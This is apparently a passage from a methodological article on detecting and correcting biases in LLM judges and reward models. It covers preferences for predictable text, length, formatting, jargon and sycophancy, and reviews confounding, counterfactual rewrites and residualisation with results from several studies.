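Noise in the human votes can also make a judge look biased towards predictable text when it isn't. Suppose the more predictable answer really is better in 70% of some group of pairs. A judge that always recognises the better answer picks the predictable one 70% of the time. A voter who recognises it too, but clicks at random in 40% of votes, picks the predictable one 62% of the time. The judge would then look biased by 8 percentage points only because it is more consistent.

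### Typicality bias in human ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the preference for familiar text back to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data *typicality bias* and write the score of an answer as

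score = true quality + α × log P(answer | prompt),

where the probability comes from a base model, one that has had no training as an assistant. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, as judged by those ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token, which is the surprise score with its sign reversed. They then used a Bradley-Terry regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

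With α at 0.57, an advantage of one nat per token raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 64%. Most pairs differ by less than that, and an advantage of one standard deviation raises that chance from 50% to about 59%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness in the regression, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also used five smaller base models to score 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the comparison did not control for correctness and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

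The HelpSteer result is the stronger of the two, but answers that are equally correct can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one with the same facts, so a preference for it would raise α even without typicality bias. The regression on matched pairs also has no term for length.

### From typical ratings to narrow output

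The optimal policy described earlier multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × score), where a larger β means that training pushes harder. If the score contains α × log P, the new probability is proportional to

(old probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true quality).

Zhang and colleagues write the exponent as 1 + α/β, because their β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and an exponent above 1 makes common answers more common. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the starting model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An exponent of 2 changes the shares to 66%, 24% and 11%, and an exponent of 5 changes them to 92%, 7% and 1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mechanism contributes to *mode collapse*, in which a trained model keeps giving a few stock responses.

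Their estimate of α doesn't show how large this effect is in practice, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average log-probability per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57 / 200, or about 0.003, on the total. With β at 10, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, while the converted value gives 1.03.

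The smaller exponent still has some effect, because the probabilities of whole answers differ by enormous factors. If the surprise scores of a model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, training lowers their mean by 10 × 0.57 × 0.1² = 0.057 nats per token, other things being equal. That is about 3% of a typical score of 2, far from collapse onto a single answer.

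The paper's remedy is a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities. On creative writing tasks, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the models were asked for one response at a time, so the trained models were evidently still capable of varied writing. However, the prompt's success is only weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the prompt might work just as well if the cause were something else.

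### Two model families, stage by stage

If preference training rewards familiar text, it may also teach the model to reward such text when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo-2 then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

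Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Eleven came out empty, which left 1,389. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers gave the judge two stories and an unfinished sentence about which was better, then compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the result over both orders and fitted

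P(first story) = a + b × (difference in surprise score) + c × (difference in log length).

A negative b means the judge leans toward the more predictable story. The surprise scores in the table come from the other family's base model.

| Stage | OLMo-2 stories, surprise | OLMo-2 judge, b | Zephyr stories, surprise | Zephyr judge, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 | −0.057 | 2.105 | +0.024 |
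| SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | −24.0% | +0.076 |
| Final | −7.7% | −0.069 | (same as DPO) | (same as DPO) |

Training made both families' stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr, but it hardly changed how the judges responded to predictability. OLMo-2's slope went from −0.057 to −0.069, so on an average pair, with a gap of 0.40 nats, its preference for the more predictable story grew from 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's slope moved in the opposite direction.

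These slopes are imprecise, and only the one for OLMo-2's base model is clearly different from zero. After seeing the results, Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated how much growth could have gone undetected. They resampled the ten prompts 5,000 times, refitted both the base and the trained judges on each resample, and took a one-sided 95% upper bound. The largest bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the widest pairs, so OLMo-2's lean could have roughly doubled without detection. With only ten prompts, this method can understate the uncertainty, so the true bound may be higher.

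The bound is still tight enough for a rough comparison with the human ratings. When two texts are almost evenly matched, an α of 0.57 amounts to about 14 percentage points per nat. The upper bounds on the judges' growth are all below 7 points per nat. If training had given these judges a lean as strong as the one in HelpSteer, the experiment would probably have detected it, although the two studies used different texts and scoring models.

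The two results are compatible. Typicality bias in preference data would pass most directly into a reward model, which learns to reproduce the verdicts in that data. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead tested trained language models by asking them a question about two stories. A model could learn from preference pairs to write familiar text without learning to choose it when asked to judge.

### Can the judge recognise a story?

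A slope means little if the judge can't do the task, and a judge that becomes competent during training could look like one that becomes biased. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore paired intact stories with copies that had the words shuffled. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact version in at least 80% of 60 pairs, with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval above 50%.

When asked which story was *better*, every judge passed, with scores from 88% to 100%. When asked which was *more creative*, both base models passed and every trained model failed. OLMo-2's trained versions chose the intact story 47% or 48% of the time, mostly because they answered "A" regardless of the order of the stories. Zephyr's SFT version chose the intact story in only 13% of pairs and confidently picked word salad in the rest. An auditor who asked only about creativity might have mistaken these answers for a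 preference for originality.

The competence check covers only one ability. When one story in a pair answered a different prompt, the same judges chose the right story only 50% to 70% of the time, so the slopes concern a story's text rather than how well it fits the prompt. The program also made a grammatical error in the question, writing "the more better response". When the researchers repeated the check on the two SFT judges with correct grammar, both passed easily.

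### The difficulty of changing only predictability

Each pair in the main experiment compared stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages write more predictably, so a judge that favours predictable stories gives almost the same results as one that favours later models' stories for some other reason. When Nik Khah and Bahreini added the difference in stage to the regression, using only the longer stories, OLMo-2's final judge changed from slightly favouring predictable stories to slightly favouring less predictable ones. They therefore make no claim about the direction of the judges' preference.

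A cleaner test would use pairs of stories from a single model that differ in predictability and little else. The researchers tried three ways of making such pairs with the final version of Zephyr. They then rated samples from two of the three for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which story was which.

Asking the model for a story it would write with less than 10% probability had no measurable effect on the surprise score. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the score by 0.77 nats per token, but the four sampled stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 for coherence, while the ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5. One of the higher-temperature stories has a river on a map, followed by a question about why the river is missing from that map.

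The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in surprise. Choosing the pairs with the widest measured gap overstates the difference, because that gap is partly luck. To correct for this, the researchers chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, which reduced it from 0.26 to 0.18 nats. Two of the four less predictable stories in this sample scored only 1 and 2 for coherence.

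Across both samples, the two human raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. With only eight pairs and two raters, who were also the researchers, this can't establish a general rule. But the failures make it hard to interpret any slope on surprise, including those in Wataoka et al. and Zhang et al., because a judge that marks down unpredictable text may be marking down text that doesn't make sense.

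### A taste that models share

Wataoka and colleagues' explanation implies that a judge should prefer its own text to any other, because that text is the most predictable to it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this preference in an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. In that experiment, five language models described products, research papers and films that people had also described. Each model then chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model.

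The same five models served as writers and judges, so the results for each type of item form a five-by-five grid, with each model's judgements of its own text on the diagonal. Żatuchin subtracted the average of the other cells from the average of the diagonal, which removes any advantage a writer has with every judge and any general preference a judge has for model-written text. Over 21,828 choices, judges favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Of the 120 ways to assign the five judges to the five writers as their "own" judge, 17 gave a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be chance.

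All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. This shared preference was far larger than any extra preference a model had for its own text. The design had an 80% chance of detecting an extra preference of 3.4 points, so a smaller one could exist.

Żatuchin discloses that he runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share one taste is relevant to that business. The counts he used are public and come from Laurito and colleagues, so others can check his calculation.

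All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other study designs give different results. Żatuchin's own test on data from Tan and colleagues (2024) found a premium of 15 points. In that test, the models chose between retrieved passages and passages a model had written to answer a question, so a judge's own text also matched the answer it would already have given. He also cites *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which reports that judges from four model families favoured other models in their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. That study includes each answer's probability under the judge in the regression, so the family coefficient should shrink if familiarity explains the family preference.

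Familiarity could still explain a preference that models share, since much the same writing may be familiar to all of them. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable each story was to a trained model than to its base model. These increases were correlated between the two model families, at 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. But Żatuchin's data contain no surprise scores, and model-written text differs from human text in many ways besides predictability, such as length, tone and structure.

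### Reward models and the style of particular models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models, some of which also penalise long answers, give higher rewards to answers that resemble a particular language model's writing. Plain sentences are likely under every language model, so a high score from one model would not be enough to show that an answer resembles that model's writing. To correct for this general predictability, they scored each answer with ten language models and subtracted from each model's score the median of the other nine.

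They divided the total log-probability by the number of bytes because models split text into tokens differently. An answer with a total surprise of 300 nats scores 2.0 nats per token if a model splits it into 150 tokens and 2.5 if another splits it into 120, but the score per byte is the same. An answer with 0.50 nats of surprise per byte under one Qwen model and a median of 0.60 under the others is relatively close to that Qwen model's style.

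The researchers computed the rank correlation between this measure and the reward over 4,800 answers. The average absolute correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Correlations with individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation.

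These correlations are small on average and don't separate style from quality. If a capable model wrote many of the better answers, related models would assign those answers higher probability than other models would, and an accurate reward model would show a positive correlation. Subtracting the median also removes predictability common to all the models, so a reward model that strongly favours clichés could show no correlation here.

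### Narrow writing and narrow taste

A policy's predictable writing may not come from a judge that favours a narrow range of text. In both model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed, nearly all the fall in surprise came at SFT, when the model was imitating examples and no judge was comparing its answers. When scored by the other family's base model, the stories became very slightly less predictable at DPO, the first stage to use preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can leave a model's output less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. An auditor who finds a repetitive policy should therefore check whether the model was already repetitive before preference training.

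Even where a judge is responsible, it may prefer scores in one direction rather than within a particular band. Under the typicality formula, the judge's score keeps rising as text becomes more probable. If surprise scores start out normally distributed, training on such a judge score shifts their whole distribution down without changing its variance. The texts can still become more alike, because there are far fewer ways to write a highly predictable answer than a moderately predictable one. The spread of surprise scores would not reveal this, but comparing the texts directly would be more likely to.

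A band preference for moderately predictable text is also plausible, since the most predictable text tends to be repetitive and the least predictable tends to be incoherent, but none of these studies could have found one. Most summarise the relationship with a single slope, correlation or win rate, and as with length, such a figure can be zero when the judge's preference peaks in the middle. Zephyr's base stories average about 2.1 nats per token and its SFT stories about 1.6. A judge whose preference peaked at 1.85 would be indifferent between a typical story from each stage, and its slope would be close to zero, like several in the table. Wataoka and colleagues plotted win rates for a range of perplexity differences, but the same difference can occur between two answers below a peak, two above it, or one on each side, so their curves can't locate a peak.

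The auditor can test for such a peak by adding the difference in squared surprise scores to the regression, as in the quadratic test for length. This also requires good texts on both sides of the peak. Good unpredictable texts will be harder to find, because Zephyr's less predictable stories often stopped making sense. Human-written stories with independent quality ratings are probably the best source.

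## From a difference in distributions to a claim about the judge

An auditor may find that a judge's chosen outputs are longer, more tightly grouped or more predictable than its rejected ones. To conclude that the judge is biased, the auditor needs three premises:

1. The chosen and rejected outputs differ in the feature.
2. The judge responds to the feature, so that changing it and nothing else would change some verdicts.
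3. The response is unwarranted, because the feature doesn't make an output better.

Variance ratios, histograms and permutation tests can establish that the groups differ, but not that the judge responds to the feature or that responding to it is a mistake.

### A length gap from a judge that ignores length

Suppose that half the answers in a pool are correct. Each answer is either long (300 words) or short (100 words), and 60% of the correct answers are long, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. The judge considers only correctness. It picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise picks at random, so a correct answer wins 75% of its comparisons and a wrong one wins 25%. On average, 100 pairs give these counts.

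| Answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 45 | 15 |
| Correct, short | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong, long | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, short | 20 | 60 |
| **Mean length (words)** | **200** | **160** |

Length has no influence on the verdicts, even though the chosen answers are 40 words longer on average and long answers win 71% of their comparisons with short ones. Correct answers win 75% of their comparisons whether they are long (45 of 60) or short (30 of 40), and wrong answers win 25% at either length. Correctness is a *confounder* here because it affects the verdict and is also correlated with length.

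Confounding can also produce the same pattern as a band preference. Suppose that correct answers have a mean length of 200 words and a variance of 400, while wrong answers either break off early or ramble, with the same mean and a variance of 8,400. Three quarters of the same judge's chosen answers are correct, so the variance of the chosen answers is 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 8,400 = 2,400. The variance of the rejected answers is 6,400. The means are equal and the rejected group is much more spread out, as it would be if the judge liked answers of about 200 words.

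An auditor who knows which answers are correct can limit the comparison to equally correct answers, but the result is only as reliable as the labels. If one label in five is wrong, the 200 answers in the table include 52 long and 48 short ones labelled correct. The long ones win 71% of their comparisons and the short ones 58%. A length effect reappears because a third of the short answers labelled correct are actually wrong, compared with 8% of the long ones. Correctness is also only one part of quality, and auditors rarely have labels for the rest.

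The source of the answers can be a confounder in the same way, for example, when a strong model wrote most of the chosen answers and a weak model wrote most of the rejected ones.

Even when a judge does respond to a feature, the response may be warranted, as when it prefers longer answers that carry more information. Someone who asks for a recipe probably wants numbered steps, so a judge is right to favour the list format there.

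### Why more verdicts don't settle the matter

Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't remove confounding. Suppose each answer has a quality q and a length x, in hundreds of words, and

log-odds that A beats B = (q of A − q of B) + c × (x of A − x of B).

The auditor wants to know c, the judge's response to length, but doesn't observe q. Suppose A has 300 words and B has 100. The judge might ignore length (c = 0) and assign them qualities of 2 and 1, or it might favour length (c = 0.5) and assign both a quality of 0.5. Both explanations give log-odds of 1. For every pair in the log, raising c by 0.5 and lowering each q by 0.5x leaves the predictions unchanged.

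*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) confirms this on 24 pools of answers. Moving c by 0.5 and refitting the qualities did not worsen the fit on any pool. A paired design, in which the judge sees two versions of the same answer, did make it possible to estimate c. The quality the versions share cancels out of the formula, leaving only the effect of the difference between them.

### Editing one feature at a time

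A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one output that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. With a reward model, the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's and averages the differences over many outputs. With a language-model judge, the auditor asks it which version is better.

Language models can produce the edits cheaply, but they tend to change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured the resulting error in an experiment where the correct answer was known. They estimated how much a reward model's score for a film review depended on whether the review began with a vowel, which should have no effect. They then added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel.

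One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o changed the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of zero for the opening vowel.

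In this method, called the rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator (RATE), the auditor compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite rather than with the original. As Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, and so did the simple difference between reviews that begin with a vowel and those that don't. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Producing both sets of rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

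The method gives an unbiased estimate under two conditions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o has to correct typos as often when it removes a feature as when it adds one. Second, the effect of those changes on the reward must add to the effect of the feature without interacting with it.

Length may well violate the first condition. A model that lengthens an answer has to add new material, which may contain a mistake, and when it shortens the answer again, it may delete the sentence with the mistake. The two versions then differ in accuracy as well as length. By contrast, a typo corrected in the first rewrite stays corrected in the second.

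On several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the simple differences between long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of comparing different texts. The same correction made the effect of sentiment larger, so confounding can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

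RATE treats a feature as present or absent, which could conceal a band preference. The judge in the earlier example deducts one point for every 50 words above or below 200. If an auditor shortens 300-word answers to 200 words, the longer version scores 2 points less than the shorter one. If the auditor lengthens 100-word answers to 200 words, the longer version scores 2 points more. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the average effect of length is zero.

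Reber and colleagues also define separate averages for outputs that begin with the feature and those that begin without it. For this judge those averages would be −2 and +2, and the opposite signs would reveal the band. A fuller test, in which each answer is written at four or five lengths and the scores are plotted, would also locate the peak.

### Five features tested on people and models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (ICLR 2026) applies the double rewrite to length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions in which the user states an opinion, and for vagueness they used research questions that call for precise answers.

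GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken the feature again. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two rewrites. Three people also judged every pair, and their majority choice counted as the human verdict.

The paper reports two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. Skew alone doesn't show a bias, because people may prefer the same version. Equal skews don't show agreement either, because a judge and a person could each prefer the version with more of the feature in half the pairs, but in opposite halves.

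Overall, the models preferred the altered version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of pairs. The averages conceal large differences between features:

- **Structure:** reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. Miscalibration was only 12.6%.
- **Length:** reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%.
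- **Jargon:** reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time, slightly less than half, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time.
- **Vagueness:** reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people in more than half the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The language-model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

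An auditor who looked only for high skew would have flagged structure and cleared jargon, when the human choices support doing the opposite. The jargon result is worse than the skews suggest. If the reward models and the people had chosen the technical answers independently, at rates of 47.5% and 20.9%, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs. They disagreed in more than 50%, so there is no sign that the reward models could predict which technical answers people would accept.

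The human verdicts are an unreliable standard for some features. The paper's agreement statistics imply that all three annotators agreed on 57% of the usable vagueness pairs but only 16% of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although these annotators could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Much of the disagreement over individual length pairs may therefore be noise in the human votes. The difference in skew is more reliable, because random votes would pull the human figure towards 50%, not down to 33.7%. The annotators agreed more on vagueness, but they were the paper's authors and knew what the study was testing.

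Agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge is right, because the people may be wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained predictors given only the surface form of two answers. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. The match doesn't show whether surface form influenced the voters or was correlated with qualities they valued.

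### Tracing a preference to the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, Skywork. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sampled 2,500 of its pairs and made a two-by-two table for each feature, counting whether the chosen answer had it and whether the rejected one did. Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature can show a preference for it. When only one answer was a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time.

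These tables show what a reward model could have learned. But they compare chosen and rejected answers, so they are open to the same confounding as any other such comparison, and the answers with lists may have been chosen because they were better answers.

The tables also explain some preferences better than others. On the edited pairs, the features correlated with human verdicts at −0.12 on average and with the reward model's verdicts at +0.36. In the training sample, the correlations for length, vagueness and sycophancy were close to those for human verdicts on the edited pairs. Since people tended to reject the longer version, an excess of longer winning responses in the training data can't easily explain why the reward models favoured longer responses.

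An intervention on the training data gives firmer evidence. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary ones. Skew fell by 30 percentage points for vagueness, 26 for jargon and 15 for length. A modest number of examples can evidently change these preferences, whatever produced them.

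### Making a correct answer longer

An audit of length can replace the human standard with a mechanical one. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

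Each of five reward models compared the incorrect solution first with the short correct one and then with the long correct one. A reward model unaffected by length should pick the correct solution equally often both times. All five showed a significant difference, but in different directions. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was short and picked it at a high rate when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked the correct solution more often when it was short, and sometimes rejected the long one in favor of the incorrect solution because of its length.

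The newer models also show that a correlation can mislead. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B tends to give longer answers higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.27. An auditor with only those scores would probably report a preference for length. But on the mathematics problems, where the researchers held correctness fixed, this model was among those that penalised length. The prompts differ, so part of the reversal may occur because the model scores length differently in mathematics, but it may also occur because better answers to the varied prompts tend to be longer.

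The test uses a single rewrite, so an expanded solution may be clumsier than the original as well as longer. It also compares only two lengths, so it may not distinguish a judge that always favours brevity from one that prefers about 170 words or one that prefers about 250. All three could mark down a 477-word solution.

### When the edit changes too much

Critics of counterfactual pairs can point to published examples that differ in more than the intended feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, one sample answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version adds a recommended daily duration, resistance training and the hormone cortisol, so it also contains more information and more jargon. In the sample pair for vagueness, the vague answer is a list of items with headings and the specific one is prose, and the reward models preferred lists.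 The published instruction for removing structure from an answer is also a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, because following that instruction would have left both versions as lists, which is unlikely to have produced a preference of nearly 90%.

One remedy is to check each pair after editing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, began with pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model removed a feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the edited pair. The researchers kept the pair only if Gemini still preferred the answer people had chosen. When the feature was length, they kept 291 of 500 pairs.

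The filter removed 42% of the pairs, which suggests that changing an answer's length often changes its quality too, though Gemini's judgements would also differ from people's on some unedited pairs. If Gemini favours long answers, the filter will discard the pairs in which length has the most influence, and the remaining pairs will understate the bias of other judges.

Zhou and colleagues measure the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edits, which separates bias from an inability to tell good answers from bad. On the length pairs, this share was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 12% and 38% for seven reward models. But an unstable but unbiased judge will also reverse some correct verdicts. Across nine types of bias, the edits changed 288 of one Skywork model's verdicts from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct, a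 difference that could be due to chance. An auditor should therefore report reversals in both directions.

A judge that ignored every edit would get a perfect score on tests of whether it ignores irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also require the verdict to change when a small edit alters what the judge is supposed to measure. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 for ignoring irrelevant edits, the scores were 0.945 on that measure and 0.319 for responding to relevant edits. Ignoring changes in length or format is of little use if the judge also misses changes in substance.

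Even a clean edit may produce a text unlike anything a policy would write. Reber and colleagues found that rewriting HH-RLHF texts twice, which should have restored their original sentiment, still shifted the distribution of rewards. GPT-4o writes both texts in a RATE pair, so both are polished, and a judge may respond differently to the same feature in rougher text. The double rewrite can't correct for this because it leaves the original texts out of the comparison. Getting a similar estimate with a different rewriting model or style of edit would be a reason to trust it more.

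### Subtracting what surface features predict

Many auditors have only a fixed set of scores and can't edit the texts, so a common alternative is *residualisation*. The auditor lists surface features such as length and formatting, fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from them, and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The residual is the adjusted score. To avoid fitting noise, the auditor predicts each score with a regression fitted to other examples.

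Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested the method on code, where the true effect of formatting was measurable. For each of 353 programming problems, they took a correct solution and made a buggy copy with one change that made it fail the problem's tests. They then added comments to both and ran the tests again to confirm that nothing else had changed. An older public reward model, built on DeBERTa, scored all four versions.

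| Comparison | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of comments on correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of comments on buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, both terse | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, both commented | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Terse correct code beats commented buggy code | 0.507 | 0.586 |
| Commented correct code beats terse buggy code | 0.615 | 0.550 |

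With the raw score, the reward model picked terse correct code over commented buggy code 50.7% of the time, barely above chance, and commented correct code over terse buggy code 61.5% of the time. Residualisation made both effects of comments indistinguishable from zero and barely changed the gaps between correct and buggy code. The two win rates moved much closer together, but their average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, so the adjustment made the errors more even without making the model much better at recognising correct code.

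The repair worked because comments were equally common on correct and buggy code. Subtracting the part of the score that comments predicted therefore removed no information about correctness. The subtraction is harmless only for judging correctness, since readers may reasonably prefer commented code for other reasons.

Correcting for length alone increased the bonus for explanatory comments on correct code from about 0.08 to 0.62. The model rewarded explanatory comments at the head of a function but penalised a bare comment line, and one length coefficient can't represent effects with opposite signs. The fuller correction was also fragile. On three styles of comment that the researchers had held back, it overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third. The effect of adding comments evidently depends on which comments an auditor adds, which is a problem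 for any counterfactual test that uses only one style of edit.

### Why agreement with labels fell

Weon and Kang then applied residualisation to existing datasets, mostly of questions and candidate answer sentences. They measured agreement by the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. For several datasets, the adjustment improved agreement on a selected part but lowered it on the whole dataset. On held-out data from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, agreement rose from 0.706 to 0.882 on the selected part and fell from 0.932 to 0.836 overall.

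The overall loss arises because one of the surface features, the number of words that a sentence shares with the question, is also real evidence of relevance. A sentence that answers "When did the *Titanic* sink?" is likely to contain "Titanic" and "sink", so subtracting the contribution of word overlap removes this evidence along with the surface effect.

The gain on the selected part is less impressive than it looks, because Weon and Kang selected the examples that a predictor using only surface features got wrong. There the surface features point in the wrong direction, so removing the part of the score that varies with them tends to help, whether or not the judge relied on them improperly. In a simulated case where the score was related to the surface feature only through quality, the adjustment still raised agreement on the selected part from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall agreement fell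 from 0.973 to 0.748.

### Checks that a harmful correction can pass

Weon and Kang adjust a score only if surface features predict the correct labels reasonably well, these features explain at least 5% of the variance in the judge's scores, and the judge does worse on the selected part than overall. These conditions are sensible, but none measures how strongly the surface features correlate with quality.

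A small model shows why this matters. Let quality q and a surface feature a each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let

score = q + 1.2a + noise.

Regressing the score on a gives a slope of 1.2 + ρ, because a also predicts q. Subtracting the prediction leaves q − ρa + noise. Along with the bias, this removes a share ρ² of the variance in quality, which is zero at ρ = 0 and 64% at ρ = 0.8. In Weon and Kang's simulation of this model, the subtraction raised agreement with true quality from 0.783 to 0.951 at ρ = 0 but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 at ρ = 0.8. The ρ = 0.8 setting still passed all three checks and showed a large gain on the selected part.

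The researchers produced similar harm with real judges by changing only which pieces of code entered the sample. As they made comments more common on correct code, the share of score variance explained by formatting rose from zero to as much as 71%, although the judges had shown no dependence on formatting. When comments and correctness coincided completely, residualisation lowered the judges' win rates by 0.27 to 0.33. The adjustment failed the checks here, but only because the judges were still accurate on the selected code.

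The auditor needs evidence from outside the scores to tell whether a correction is safe. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a simulation in which correcting for a feature helped when the feature's correlation with quality was below about 0.45 and hurt above that. It proposes collecting a few trusted verdicts and enabling the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them. In tests on five judges, this rule never enabled a harmful correction for a legitimate feature when given at least ten trusted verdicts.

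Newer judges may depend less on surface features, which would leave less for such corrections to remove. Weon and Kang ran four tests on three current language-model judges, and surface features explained less than the required 5% of the variance in every test. They explained 3.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 31% and 36% for two older scoring models, and 0% in the three tests on code. Four tests are too few to show how common surface dependence still is, and the measure detects only linear effects, so it could miss even a strong band preference.

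## What a clean result leaves undetected

A judge can be biased even when its chosen and rejected outputs match in mean, spread and histogram. Opposite preferences can cancel out, the auditor may have measured the wrong features, or training may produce outputs unlike any in the audit.

### Groups that cancel out

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of personal preferences attributed to 50 famous people. They picked the people along 11 axes, such as politics, diet and profession, so that people on the same axis would often disagree. A small language model wrote varied answers to questions these people might ask, and GPT-4 predicted which answer each person would prefer.

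Across the whole dataset, the length difference between chosen and rejected answers is close to zero, but for the five AI professors the chosen answers are clearly longer. GPT-4's explanations for this group use words such as "expert" much more often than its explanations for other groups, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it assumed professors want as much detail as possible. Real professors may not want that much, and the small check in which human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's choices covered only politicians and people known for their diets. For an audit of GPT-4, it hardly matters what real professors want, because GPT-4 prefers longer answers for this group either way.

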